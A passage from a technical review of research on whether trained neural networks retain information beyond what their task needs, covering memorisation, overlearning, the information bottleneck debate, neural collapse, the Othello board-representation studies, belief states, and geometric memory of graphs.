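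The other answer is that spare capacity fills with memorised examples. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text and separated what a model had learned about language in general from what it retained about its training sentences. Models memorised until their capacity was full, which took roughly 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, and only then began to improve on new text. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples, and that this produces general patterns. Memorised sentences lower the training loss but mostly don't help the model predict new text. They are not a world model, because they record observations rather than the process that produced them.

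Song and Ye tested how spare capacity affects what networks learn, using division in modular (clock) arithmetic, where networks can either memorise the training answers or learn the rule. With a clock of 113 hours, memorising the answers takes about 43,000 bits, which they estimate requires about 55,000 parameters. Many networks above this size learned the rule straight away, although they had room to memorise the answers. Only considerably larger networks memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking.

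Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly a network memorises with how quickly it learns the rule. Memorising random labels took around 3,100 passes through the data when the labels filled half of a network's capacity, but only about 37 when they filled a tenth. Extra capacity speeds up learning the rule much less, so memorising is faster in large enough networks. The network size at which the two times are equal only roughly predicts the start of grokking, and the experiments cover small two-layer transformers on a task with an exact rule. Still, they are good evidence that a network with room to memorise doesn't necessarily do so before it learns the rule.

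Large language models may have little spare room. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per training token, so storing one kind of content leaves less room for others. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts "junk", and each useful fact appeared 100 times, their models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. When every useful passage began with a special token, the models stored half as much. Storing the junk still lowers the training loss, so it isn't surplus to the training task, even if nobody has a use for it.

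## Information kept although the task does not use it

Some information in a network's input, unlike stored junk text, can't lower the training loss, such as the colour of the ink when the task is to read a handwritten number. Training might remove that information before it reaches the output, leave it as readable as it was in the untrained network, or make it more readable. Distinguishing the last two requires probing the network before training as well as after.

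Braun and colleagues' linear networks could carry irrelevant input into the hidden layer and cancel it before the output. A tiny example shows why training on the loss alone may leave it there. Suppose the input has a relevant part r and an irrelevant part s, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is r. One hidden unit computes r + s and another computes s − r. Half the first minus half the second gives r, so the output is perfect, yet half of each added together gives s. In general, if hidden unit i computes uᵢr + vᵢs and has output weight aᵢ, the mean squared error is

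(1 − Σ aᵢuᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢvᵢ)².

The second term penalises only the total effect of s on the output. Once the contributions cancel, the gradient is zero, so the weights vᵢ stop changing. With weight decay, the vᵢ keep shrinking until the hidden units no longer encode s.

### Overlearning

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) say a network is "overlearning" when it is trained for a simple objective but also learns to recognise attributes that are not part of that objective. They trained networks for seven tasks, then for each one trained a second network to predict an attribute from the first network's last hidden layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

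| Trained to predict | Attribute read out | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 |
| Gender, from a face (500 people) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 |
| Mortality risk, from medical records | Age group | 16.0 | 32.5 |
| Author's age, from a tweet | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 |
| Score, from a review | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 |
| Indoors or outdoors, from a photo | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 |
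| Identity, from a picture of a head | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.5 | 88.0 |

Some of these attributes may help with the task. Knowing who a person is also tells you their gender, and knowing that a scene is a kitchen tells you it is indoors. Song and Shmatikov report a correlation of only 0.044 between gender and identity on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, but the standard formula should give 1 because identity determines gender in these data. The networks for scenes and heads also started with layers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the attributes may have become readable before training on the task in the table began.

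Race is a better example, because it is almost unrelated to gender in these data. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, they could still read the race of new faces with 61–62% accuracy. The network can't have learned racial categories from differences it never saw, so its general visual features probably carry this information. They could have tested that explanation by trying to read race from an untrained network, but they didn't.

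Song and Shmatikov compared "re-purposed" networks with networks trained from scratch. They took the gender classifier's lower layers, added new upper layers, and trained the result to identify people using 2–10% as much data as before. It beat a network trained from random weights on the same small dataset by 7 to 15 percentage points. Training on gender had therefore produced features that help to tell people apart. For race, the gain was at most 5 points. Song and Shmatikov write that re-purposed networks always did better, but in their results for medical records, the re-purposed networks did worse in three of five comparisons.

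"Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" compares networks trained to classify gender with networks trained to classify race or identity, to find out when and where networks learn attributes their task does not need. The networks' lower layers became very similar early in training. The paper conjectures that complex data force a network to develop general features, whatever its objective. As support, it reports that a gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people. This shows that more varied data change a network more, but it does not show that the attributes become easier to read from the network.

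### The cost of removing an attribute

Song and Shmatikov also tried to prevent overlearning by "censoring" the representation z. In the adversarial method, a second network tries to read the attribute s from z while the first learns to predict the label y and frustrate the second. The first network minimises, and the second maximises, the average of

γ log p(s | z) − log p(y | z),

where γ sets the strength of censoring. Another method directly penalises information about s, and about the input in general.

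The results varied widely. For indoor and outdoor scenes, the second method cut accuracy on scene type from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to chance, and lowered performance on the main task by only 1.6 points. For pictures of heads, the same method cut accuracy on identity from 77.3% to 29.6%, yet the second network still determined with 82.0% accuracy whether two heads came from one photo. Adversarial censoring reduced accuracy on race to 53.3%, but a transformation that Song and Shmatikov trained to undo the censoring raised it to 59.4%.

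Blocking re-purposing requires censoring the lower layers too. At the strongest setting, censoring the first layer of a gender classifier reduced its accuracy by 45 points, to the level of guessing. A weaker setting removed nearly all the advantage of re-purposing and reduced accuracy by 1.7 points. Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks. This conclusion fits the results for heads better than those for scenes. Their broader objection is that censoring requires a list of unwanted attributes and training examples that show them.

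*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in networks designed to predict an answer from a few human-named concepts. The networks' representations held information outside those concepts. A stricter version that penalized this extra information removed most of it without much harm to the concepts. But accuracy on the final answer fell as the penalty rose, because some of the extra information had been helping to predict the answer.

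### Language properties made useless on purpose

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, controlled relevance more directly. Their networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In one version of the data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe could nevertheless distinguish past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on equally many sentences of both kinds. (These figures are for one type of recurrent network, and guessing gives 50%.)

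Most of this information came from an earlier task, because the networks started with word vectors that another procedure had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Because tense was constant, training also had no differences in tense to suppress.

Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem by using an artificial task. Two strings of letters match if both start with a or both start with b, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The presence of c varied in training but never affected the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller sentence representations, down to 10 units from 600, did the main task equally well but retained c less well. Networks therefore seem to keep more unneeded information when their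 representations are larger. But the researchers did not probe untrained networks, so they can't tell whether training built this information or merely failed to remove it.

### Training strengthens some features and weakens others

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained standard image classifiers to report the shape, texture or colour of objects in generated pictures, where the three features varied independently. Linear probes could identify all three above chance even before the classifiers were trained. On a related dataset, where small letters formed the outline of a large letter, probes on one untrained network identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

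Training made the target feature easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. It made the irrelevant features harder to read than in the untrained network, but they could still be read with above-chance accuracy.

Training also weakened some relevant features. When colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable from one of the networks after training, but shape was less readable in some layers than before. The networks never preferred texture to shape in the tests, and their order of preference (colour, shape, texture) matched how readable the features were before training. A feature that is hard to find in a trained network may be useful for the task but redundant.

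### Lazy and rich training

How much of the initial representation survives training also depends on how far the weights have to move. For example, a network with two weights might have the hidden activation w₁x and the output w₂w₁x, and training might have to raise the product w₂w₁ by 1. If both weights start at 10, each only has to reach about 10.05, and the hidden activation changes by half a per cent. If both start at 0.1, each has to reach about 1, and the hidden activation grows tenfold. Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich.

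Lazy training leaves irrelevant information about as readable as it was before training. In rich training, the features that the task uses can grow until they dominate the representation, while the others stay small. Small features may still be readable, because a probe can magnify them if there is little noise. *Position* (2025) points out that practical networks often start with small weights, which pushes them towards rich training. Very wide networks can still train lazily, because tiny changes in many weights add up at the output.

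Most networks keep some of the information their task does not use and discard the rest. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, a network trained on one feature resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different feature. Training had changed the representation but left much of the initial one intact.

### The dispute over compression

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that training routinely discards irrelevant input. Their "information bottleneck" account uses mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits that knowing A provides about B. An ideal hidden layer T would have a high I(T; Y), where Y is the label, and a low I(X; T), where X is the input. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes two phases of training in this account. Both quantities rise during the fitting phase, then I(X; T) falls during a much longer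 compression phase.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that three claims of this account do not hold in general: that training has these two phases, that compression explains why networks perform well on new data, and that compression results from the randomness of training on small batches. Compression appeared with non-linear functions such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, but not with the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and has no upper limit. It also appeared when each update used all the training data, which removes the randomness.

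A network without noise usually gives different inputs at least slightly different activations, so researchers measuring information grouped nearby activations into bins before counting bits. Suppose a tanh unit multiplies its input by a weight w, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the bins are 0.1 wide. At w = 1, the binned activations carry almost 4 bits. At w = 100, nearly all activations fall into the two outermost bins, which leaves about 1.2 bits. The measured information falls as the weight grows, although the exact activations still differ.

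Saxe and colleagues found that when an input had relevant and irrelevant parts, the hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part. This happened during fitting rather than in a later phase, and the total information about the input could rise throughout. A fall in total information is therefore not a reliable test of whether a network discards what it doesn't need.

*Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image classifiers, even with tanh activations. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a study that found compression consistently only in the output layer. But *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still accepts the two-phase account, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports both phases in the training of larger language models, including one with 7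 billion parameters.

That evidence comes from much larger networks than the original ones, but it needs careful interpretation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites a review of this literature in which the choice of estimator strongly affected the results. It is also harder to say which input is irrelevant for a language model, since almost any detail of a text may help to predict a later word.

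### Neural collapse

Neural collapse discards information more drastically. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports it in classifiers that were trained further after they had stopped making errors on the training set. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all examples of a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The means become equally far apart (for three classes, 120° from one another), the output weights line up with them, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

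If collapse were complete, the last layer would encode only the class. A probe on a collapsed gender classifier would recover one bit, the person's gender. Knowing only that, someone could identify at most 2.8% of the people in Song and Shmatikov's pictures, by always guessing the most frequently pictured person of that gender. Song and Shmatikov identified 33.7%, so the layer had not completely collapsed on the pictures they tested.

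Neural collapse on training examples does not necessarily carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it did not carry over in a standard image classifier, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on new data or new tasks. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) argues that collapse may not occur in standard training at all.

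According to *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), earlier layers collapse to varying degrees. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the effect in those layers as weaker. For networks that learn without labels, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes a milder form of collapse, in which variation shrinks only along the directions that matter for a decision and can survive in others.

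A network can also retain a feature that has disappeared from its output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, studied a small network that compresses and reconstructs its input. After one feature had disappeared from the output, restoring a single bias (a constant added before the output's threshold) partly brought it back. Restoring the bias worked less well when the hidden representation had also changed, but flexible probes still detected traces of the feature.

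### Layers and conditions that favour retention

Probes usually recover less from deeper layers, but training is only partly responsible. Spiridonov and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and measured how well a linear function can reconstruct each layer's input from its output. They left out layers whose filters cover one pixel. In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last.

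Layers with random weights lost about as much information as trained ones. Averaged over the layers of each network, training changed the share of information recovered by between −10 and +4 percentage points, and it lowered the share in 10 of 13 networks. The share depended more consistently on a layer's width relative to the number of directions in which its input varied. In one network, four layers that each turn 1,152 numbers into 128 retained 52%, 85%, 52% and 38%. The input to the second layer varied in about half as many directions as the inputs to the others. These figures cover all the information in a layer's input, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

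Information also tends to persist because, in most current language models, each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. To remove information, a layer must cancel what is already there. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested three such models that also accept images. They asked yes-or-no questions about one kind of object in a photograph, requested a one-word answer, and probed the activations that produce it. When the question was not about people, linear probes could still detect with 93–94% accuracy whether the photograph contained a person, compared with 50% by guessing.

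The scores for "yes" and "no" contained none of this information about people, but the 66 to 82 highest scores for possible next words together predicted it with 73–84% accuracy. The one-word answer doesn't require these details, but the models' training may, because, as Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, a general-purpose model also has to handle follow-up questions and other tasks that nobody specified in advance.

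Information the task does not use is therefore most likely to remain in wide layers before the output, in networks whose layers add to their input, and after training on varied data. Weight decay, narrow layers and long training on a fixed set of classes make it less likely to remain.

Whether a network keeps unused information also depends on the kind of information. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network 32 input bits. Half of them carried a feature that one linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a feature that requires XOR. A probe on the last hidden layer could read single input bits with around 80% accuracy, even when they did not help to predict the label, but it could read the XOR feature reliably only when the network was using it. It is much easier to explain why a network keeps unused input than why it would compute a feature that the task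 doesn't need, and a detailed world model usually has to consist of computed features.

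## Detailed internal models in networks trained on games, maps and sequences

The position on an Othello board is a computed feature, because getting it from a list of moves requires working out which discs each move turned over. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on such lists and looked for a representation of the board inside it (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Three of the six researchers later proposed the definition of a world model that requires a simple readout.

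### A board inside a network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs on the board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

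The network was an eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no information about which squares are neighbours or even that there is a board. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. It can't have done this by memorising games. Othello has four possible first moves, and a network trained without any of the games that begin with one of them still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

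Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong in each network's best layer. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The last column is for a network trained on about 140,000 games between human players.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on random games | Trained on human games |
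|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 | 23.6 |
| Two-layer network | 25.4 | 1.7 | 9.4 |

The two-layer probe did no better than the linear one on an untrained network, so its success on the trained networks was not due only to its extra flexibility. Training had made the board much easier to decode, but linear probes could still barely recover it, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was fundamentally non-linear.

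### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. They labelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. On the same network, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, up from 75.0% when the labels were "black" and "white".

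The two sets of labels differ by an XOR. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. A linear function of "mine or yours" and "whose turn" can't compute this, but it can still separate empty squares from occupied ones. If about 53% of squares are empty and a probe guesses the colours of the others at random, it will be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, close to the error rates of the failed linear probes.

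Nanda and colleagues also probed a network with random weights and got about 35% accuracy. This is a strange control, because always answering "empty" should do better. The untrained network in the earlier study is a more convincing baseline, though that study used the old labels. Picking the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy.

The new labels also suit the task better. If every disc changed colour and the players swapped sides, the legal moves would be the same. A network that predicts legal moves therefore has to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, but it doesn't need to represent which are black.

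### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one square. They edited five successive layers because later layers could otherwise restore the original colour from unedited information. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared the network's top eight predictions with those moves and counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

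The edited network made an average of 0.12 such errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. The edits worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59, so the network was not recalling what usually follows a familiar position.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. They changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations in each layer. This produced an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and produced an average of 0.02 errors. The network's predictions therefore depend on its board representation.

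### How much of the board does the task need?

The network outputs only a move, but its task still requires information about the board, because the rules of Othello define legal moves by the colours of the discs. To predict legal moves perfectly, the network has to work out whether each empty square has a suitable line of discs. The layer just before the output needs only the set of legal moves, but earlier layers need the discs that determine it.

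This argument doesn't apply to every disc in every position. When one empty square is left, predicting the legal moves requires only the colours of the discs in line with that square. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network's middle layers sometimes contained the correct legal moves before they contained the complete board. Their probes also became less accurate towards the end of games. They suggest that simpler methods may be enough when few squares are empty, and later work has found rules of thumb in these networks. But edits to the network's internal board in the second half of games still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network was still using that board.

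Which squares affect a network's prediction also depends on the games it was trained on. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the predicted move. For the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal, while for the network trained on human games, many others mattered too. This fits the second network's task, because human players choose among legal moves for strategic reasons, and predicting their choices requires information about more of the board.

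This is a state model. Nanda and colleagues also found that linear probes could detect which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, errors measured against the board with that disc unflipped fell from 1.686 to 0.486. But the "flipped" directions represent the results of a move already made, so they aren't a transition model.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models of different designs. Models that started from random weights predicted illegal moves 36–74% of the time after training on 2,000 random games, 8–16% after 2 million and less than 0.1% after the full set. When they had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate was still 3–6% after the full set. Models that had already learned language often did worse than those that started from random weights.

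Yuan and Søgaard also used linear maps to match the models' representations with one another. They describe the models' board features as highly similar and report up to 99% accuracy in locating board positions without labelled pairs. They consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided. That claim seems too strong for the similarity between models, because they compared the final layers, which feed the output directly. Models that predict the same legal moves need similar information there, however they calculate it. The edits in the earlier studies are better evidence that the board features help to produce the predictions.

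### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game determine the board. In many other processes, the observations leave the hidden state uncertain, so the best predictor has to keep a probability for each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call this set of probabilities a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they looked for it in transformers trained to predict the next symbol.

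One example is a process that produces 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats this cycle forever. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. An observer who starts watching at a random time at first gives each position a probability of ⅓.

Suppose the first symbol is 1. The "0" position could not have produced it, the "1" position was certain to, and the coin toss had a 50% chance. Multiplying these chances by each position's starting probability of ⅓ gives 0, ⅓ and ⅙. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0, ⅔ and ⅓. The process then moves on one position, so there is a ⅔ chance that the coin toss is next and a ⅓ chance that the fixed 0 is next. The table continues the calculation.

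| Symbols so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Coin toss is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next symbol has the same chance of being 1, although the beliefs are very different. Suppose the next symbol is 0 in both cases. After "0, 1, 0", the last 0 must have come from the coin, so the following symbol is certain to be 0. After "1, 0, 0", the following symbol is certain to be 1. A predictor that merged the two histories because they gave the same forecast would lose a distinction needed to predict the symbol after next. The causal states from computational mechanics preserve such distinctions.

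Shai and colleagues tested this with two other processes. The first has three hidden states, and its possible belief states, plotted in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer on sequences from the process and fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the map's outputs. It became clearer during training and was still visible when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points all collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

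The belief states in that process already differ in their forecasts of the next symbol, so it doesn't test for distinctions that matter only later. The second process repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast, which makes the test possible. For every pair of belief states, Shai and colleagues compared the distance between the network's two representations with the distance between the correct beliefs, and with the distance between the forecasts. The beliefs accounted for the distances between representations much better (R² = 0.95) than the forecasts did (R² = 0.31).

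A linear map could recover the beliefs for this process only from all the layers together, not from the final layer or any other single layer. Using all the layers gives the map more numbers to fit, which makes it easier to find a pattern. However, the fit improved as the network's prediction loss fell, which would be surprising if the extra numbers alone explained the fit. It also makes sense that the final layer lacks some distinctions between beliefs, because the output doesn't need them.

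### Is a belief about later symbols surplus?

The current prediction does not require distinguishing "1, 0" from "0, 1". A recurrent network has to keep the distinction to predict the whole sequence, as in the example of the lamp, but a transformer could in principle work it out later from the earlier symbols. Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that transformers also need it for the best possible predictions.

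A transformer may benefit from computing the distinction early even if it doesn't have to, because later positions can read the activations at earlier ones and reuse the result. Training can encourage this, since the loss covers the next symbol at every position and an error on a later symbol also changes the weights that produced the earlier activations. The network therefore does better on the whole task if each position also computes information that later positions can use.

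Good prediction doesn't require belief states to be arranged linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR process perfectly, even though the belief states are not linearly readable from it. Something about training must therefore favour the linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues made no edits like the ones for Othello, so they did not test whether the trained network uses the beliefs. Their evidence shows structure that the training task did not specify and that is probably useful, but it doesn't rule out that some of it is unused.

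### Coordinates in language models

It is harder to tell whether a general language model represents more than its task needs. The coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) read from Llama-2 are an example, although simple word statistics already contain much of this information.

In their paper on what counts as a world model, Li and colleagues explain why that should be expected. Nearby places tend to appear with similar words, such as the names of the same rivers, regions and languages. Latent semantic analysis compresses tables of word counts into a few dimensions, and researchers have known since its early days that such counts contain a rough linear model of many concepts. The paper that introduced GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, used compressed counts as a baseline, and their performance was close to that of the final vectors.

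The result would mean little without the compression. Suppose we count how often each of 50,000 words appears near each of 5,000 city names. A linear function of those counts has 50,000 adjustable weights to match 5,000 latitudes. It can almost certainly match them exactly, and it could match 5,000 random numbers just as well. The map is interesting only if it appears in a few dominant dimensions, or if the probe works for cities not used to fit it.

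Language models are not explicitly trained to represent the coordinates of places, but it is hard to argue that their task does not need them. Texts mention journeys, borders, climates and time zones, and a model that can tell where a place is will predict some of their words better. Showing that the coordinates are unnecessary would require evidence that a language model can reach the same loss without them. Even if it can't, the task might require much less precision than the probes find.

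### Maps in blind navigation agents

The reason for an internal map is clearer in model-free navigation agents, which have no built-in world model. Li and colleagues cite Wijmans and colleagues (2023), who reported neural "maps" in the memories of blind agents, and compare these maps to the cells in a rat's brain that respond to its location.

An agent without vision can't look around to find out where it is, so it has to combine its past movements with whatever else it senses. It may therefore need some record of location and obstacles to reach a goal efficiently. The agent is not explicitly trained to build such a map. Whether the map contains more than the task needs depends on how detailed it is. For example, to get home, the agent might need to know the position of one doorway but not the shape of every room it has crossed.

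### Memorised links that form a map

The strongest candidate for structure that a task does not need comes from networks trained to memorise graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to take one point and name another directly linked to it. A network can do this with a lookup table of the links and does not need a map.

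Suppose a road links town A to B, B to C, and C to D. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call associative memory, each town u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate matrix W stores the links. The score Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) is high if towns u and v are directly linked and close to zero otherwise. A is not directly linked to C or D, so both pairs score about zero, and nothing shows that D is farther from A than C is.

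In geometric memory, the vectors themselves encode the links, and the score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v). For example, we can place the towns on a quarter of a circle with radius 1, at angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The score for two towns is then the cosine of the angle between them.

| Towns | Links apart | Lookup table | Positions on the arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
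| A and D | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both memories give a town's neighbours, but the second also gives the distance between towns that never appeared together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this kind of arrangement in transformers, in simpler networks and in Mamba, a sequence model with a different architecture. They warn that pictures of the vectors can show that a geometry exists but not how much long-range structure it has, so they recommend checking the scores between distant points.

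### What the geometry is useful for

They first demonstrated the effect with a harder task. Their graph had a central root from which many separate paths of equal length led outwards. The networks memorised every link in both directions and learned to write out the path from the root to some of the endpoints. They then had to do the same for endpoints whose complete paths had not appeared in training.

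The first step away from the root is hard with a lookup table, because every branch starts with a valid link. To find the right branch, the network would have to trace the links back from the endpoint. Learning to combine these lookups without being trained on the intermediate steps should take time that grows exponentially with the length of the path. With a geometric memory, the network can choose the branch whose first point lies closest to the endpoint.

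Transformers had failed at an earlier version of this task, in which each input listed the links of a new graph. They succeeded, even on very large graphs, when the links were stored in the weights instead. But this success alone doesn't show that the geometry is more than the task needs, because the training data included complete paths and the geometry helps with those.

The better evidence is that the geometry also appears when networks train only on single links, a task that doesn't require the distances between unlinked points. Those distances don't add entropy, though. In the example with four towns, each town has a different set of neighbours, so any network that gets all the links right must distinguish the four. That takes 2 bits if the towns are equally common, and the positions on the arc also contain 2 bits. The task doesn't need the arrangement, since four arbitrary vectors and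 a table would answer every question equally well. The network still uses the geometry, because the same vectors produce the answers about neighbours.

### Why a network would build the geometry

Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the usual explanations for this geometry fail. The training examples don't require long-range distances. The geometry appears even when the network has enough dimensions for a lookup table, so a lack of space can't be forcing it to compress the links. It also appears when it is harder to find than the table.

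The geometry also isn't always a shorter description than a list of the links. A tree with 10,000 points has only 9,999 links, but if each point has a vector of ten numbers, the geometry takes 100,000 numbers. This is a problem for theories in which training selects the simplest solution, at least if we measure simplicity by description length.

As a partial explanation, they analysed a much smaller model similar to Node2Vec, a method that turns the points of a graph into vectors. Let A be a matrix of the graph's links, with a 1 for each linked pair. The entries of A^ℓ then give the number of routes of ℓ links between any two points. A stretches some directions more than others, by factors called eigenvalues, and the differences grow with each multiplication. If two eigenvalues are 2 and 1, A^10 stretches the first direction 1,024 times as much as the second. The directions with the largest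 eigenvalues therefore contain most of the information about long routes.

In the small model, ordinary training on single links favoured these leading directions, without any of the usual pressures to compress. That would explain the source of the long-range information, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether the same explanation holds for deep networks. The small model's geometry was also cleaner than that of transformers, which suggests that transformers store links partly in a lookup table. The experiments cover artificial graphs, so they provide good evidence that surplus geometry can arise but little evidence of how much of it large language models contain.

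### A world map from seven tasks

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) used a real map to study how the choice of task affects what a network represents. Park gave 5,075 cities random identification numbers and trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about them, without ever giving the networks coordinates. Most of the tasks were to find distances, angles, areas, perimeters or compass directions. The other two were to determine whether a city lies inside a shape formed by other cities and whether two lines between cities cross.

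Networks that were each trained on a single task formed very different representations. Linear probes could still recover the coordinates almost perfectly from every network except the one trained on crossing lines, which failed to learn its task. Each task determines most of the map, which makes this result less surprising. The table lists the changes to the map that would leave every answer the same.

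| Task | Changes that leave the answers the same | Shape of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | shifting, turning or mirroring | threads |
| Angle | the same, and enlarging or shrinking | a two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass direction | shifting, enlarging or shrinking | separate clusters |
| Inside a shape | shifting, turning, mirroring, stretching or slanting | diffuse |

A linear probe can undo all of these changes, so it will find the original coordinates in any network whose internal map differs from the original only by such a change. Memorising answers would also not be enough for high accuracy on new questions. There are about 12.9 million pairs of cities, and the training set for the distance task had 1 million examples. The networks are not asked for coordinates, but they need most of that information to reach the accuracy they do. Park also considers it unsurprising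 that probes can find the coordinates.

### Training on several tasks

Networks trained on more than one task arranged the cities more similarly to one another than networks trained on a single task did. Park measured this with centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same items, from 0 to 1. Networks trained on different single tasks scored as low as 0.48, excluding the failed crossing task. Networks trained on two tasks always scored above 0.84, even when they had no task in common. Adding a third task made little further difference in the later layers.

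According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, training on many tasks causes this kind of convergence. The result also fits the theorem in which a shared representation becomes worth learning once enough tasks use it. Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks and not just the amount of data. However, while every network processed the same total number of examples, those trained on two tasks had twice as many different examples as those trained on one. A network trained on 2 million different examples of one task would be a better comparison.

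Networks learned the crossing task only when Park also trained them on another task, and any of the other tasks worked. Park suggests that the other task supplies the coordinates that crossing needs. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the world map was visible in the directions along which the representations varied most, so Park did not need to fit a probe to the coordinates.

### New cities that did not join the map

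Such a clean map suggests that all seven tasks use the same representation of each city. Park tested this with 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. In the first experiments, Park further trained (fine-tuned) the seven-task network on questions about these cities from only one task, along with some of the original data. If the tasks share one map, learning where the new cities are should help with the other six.

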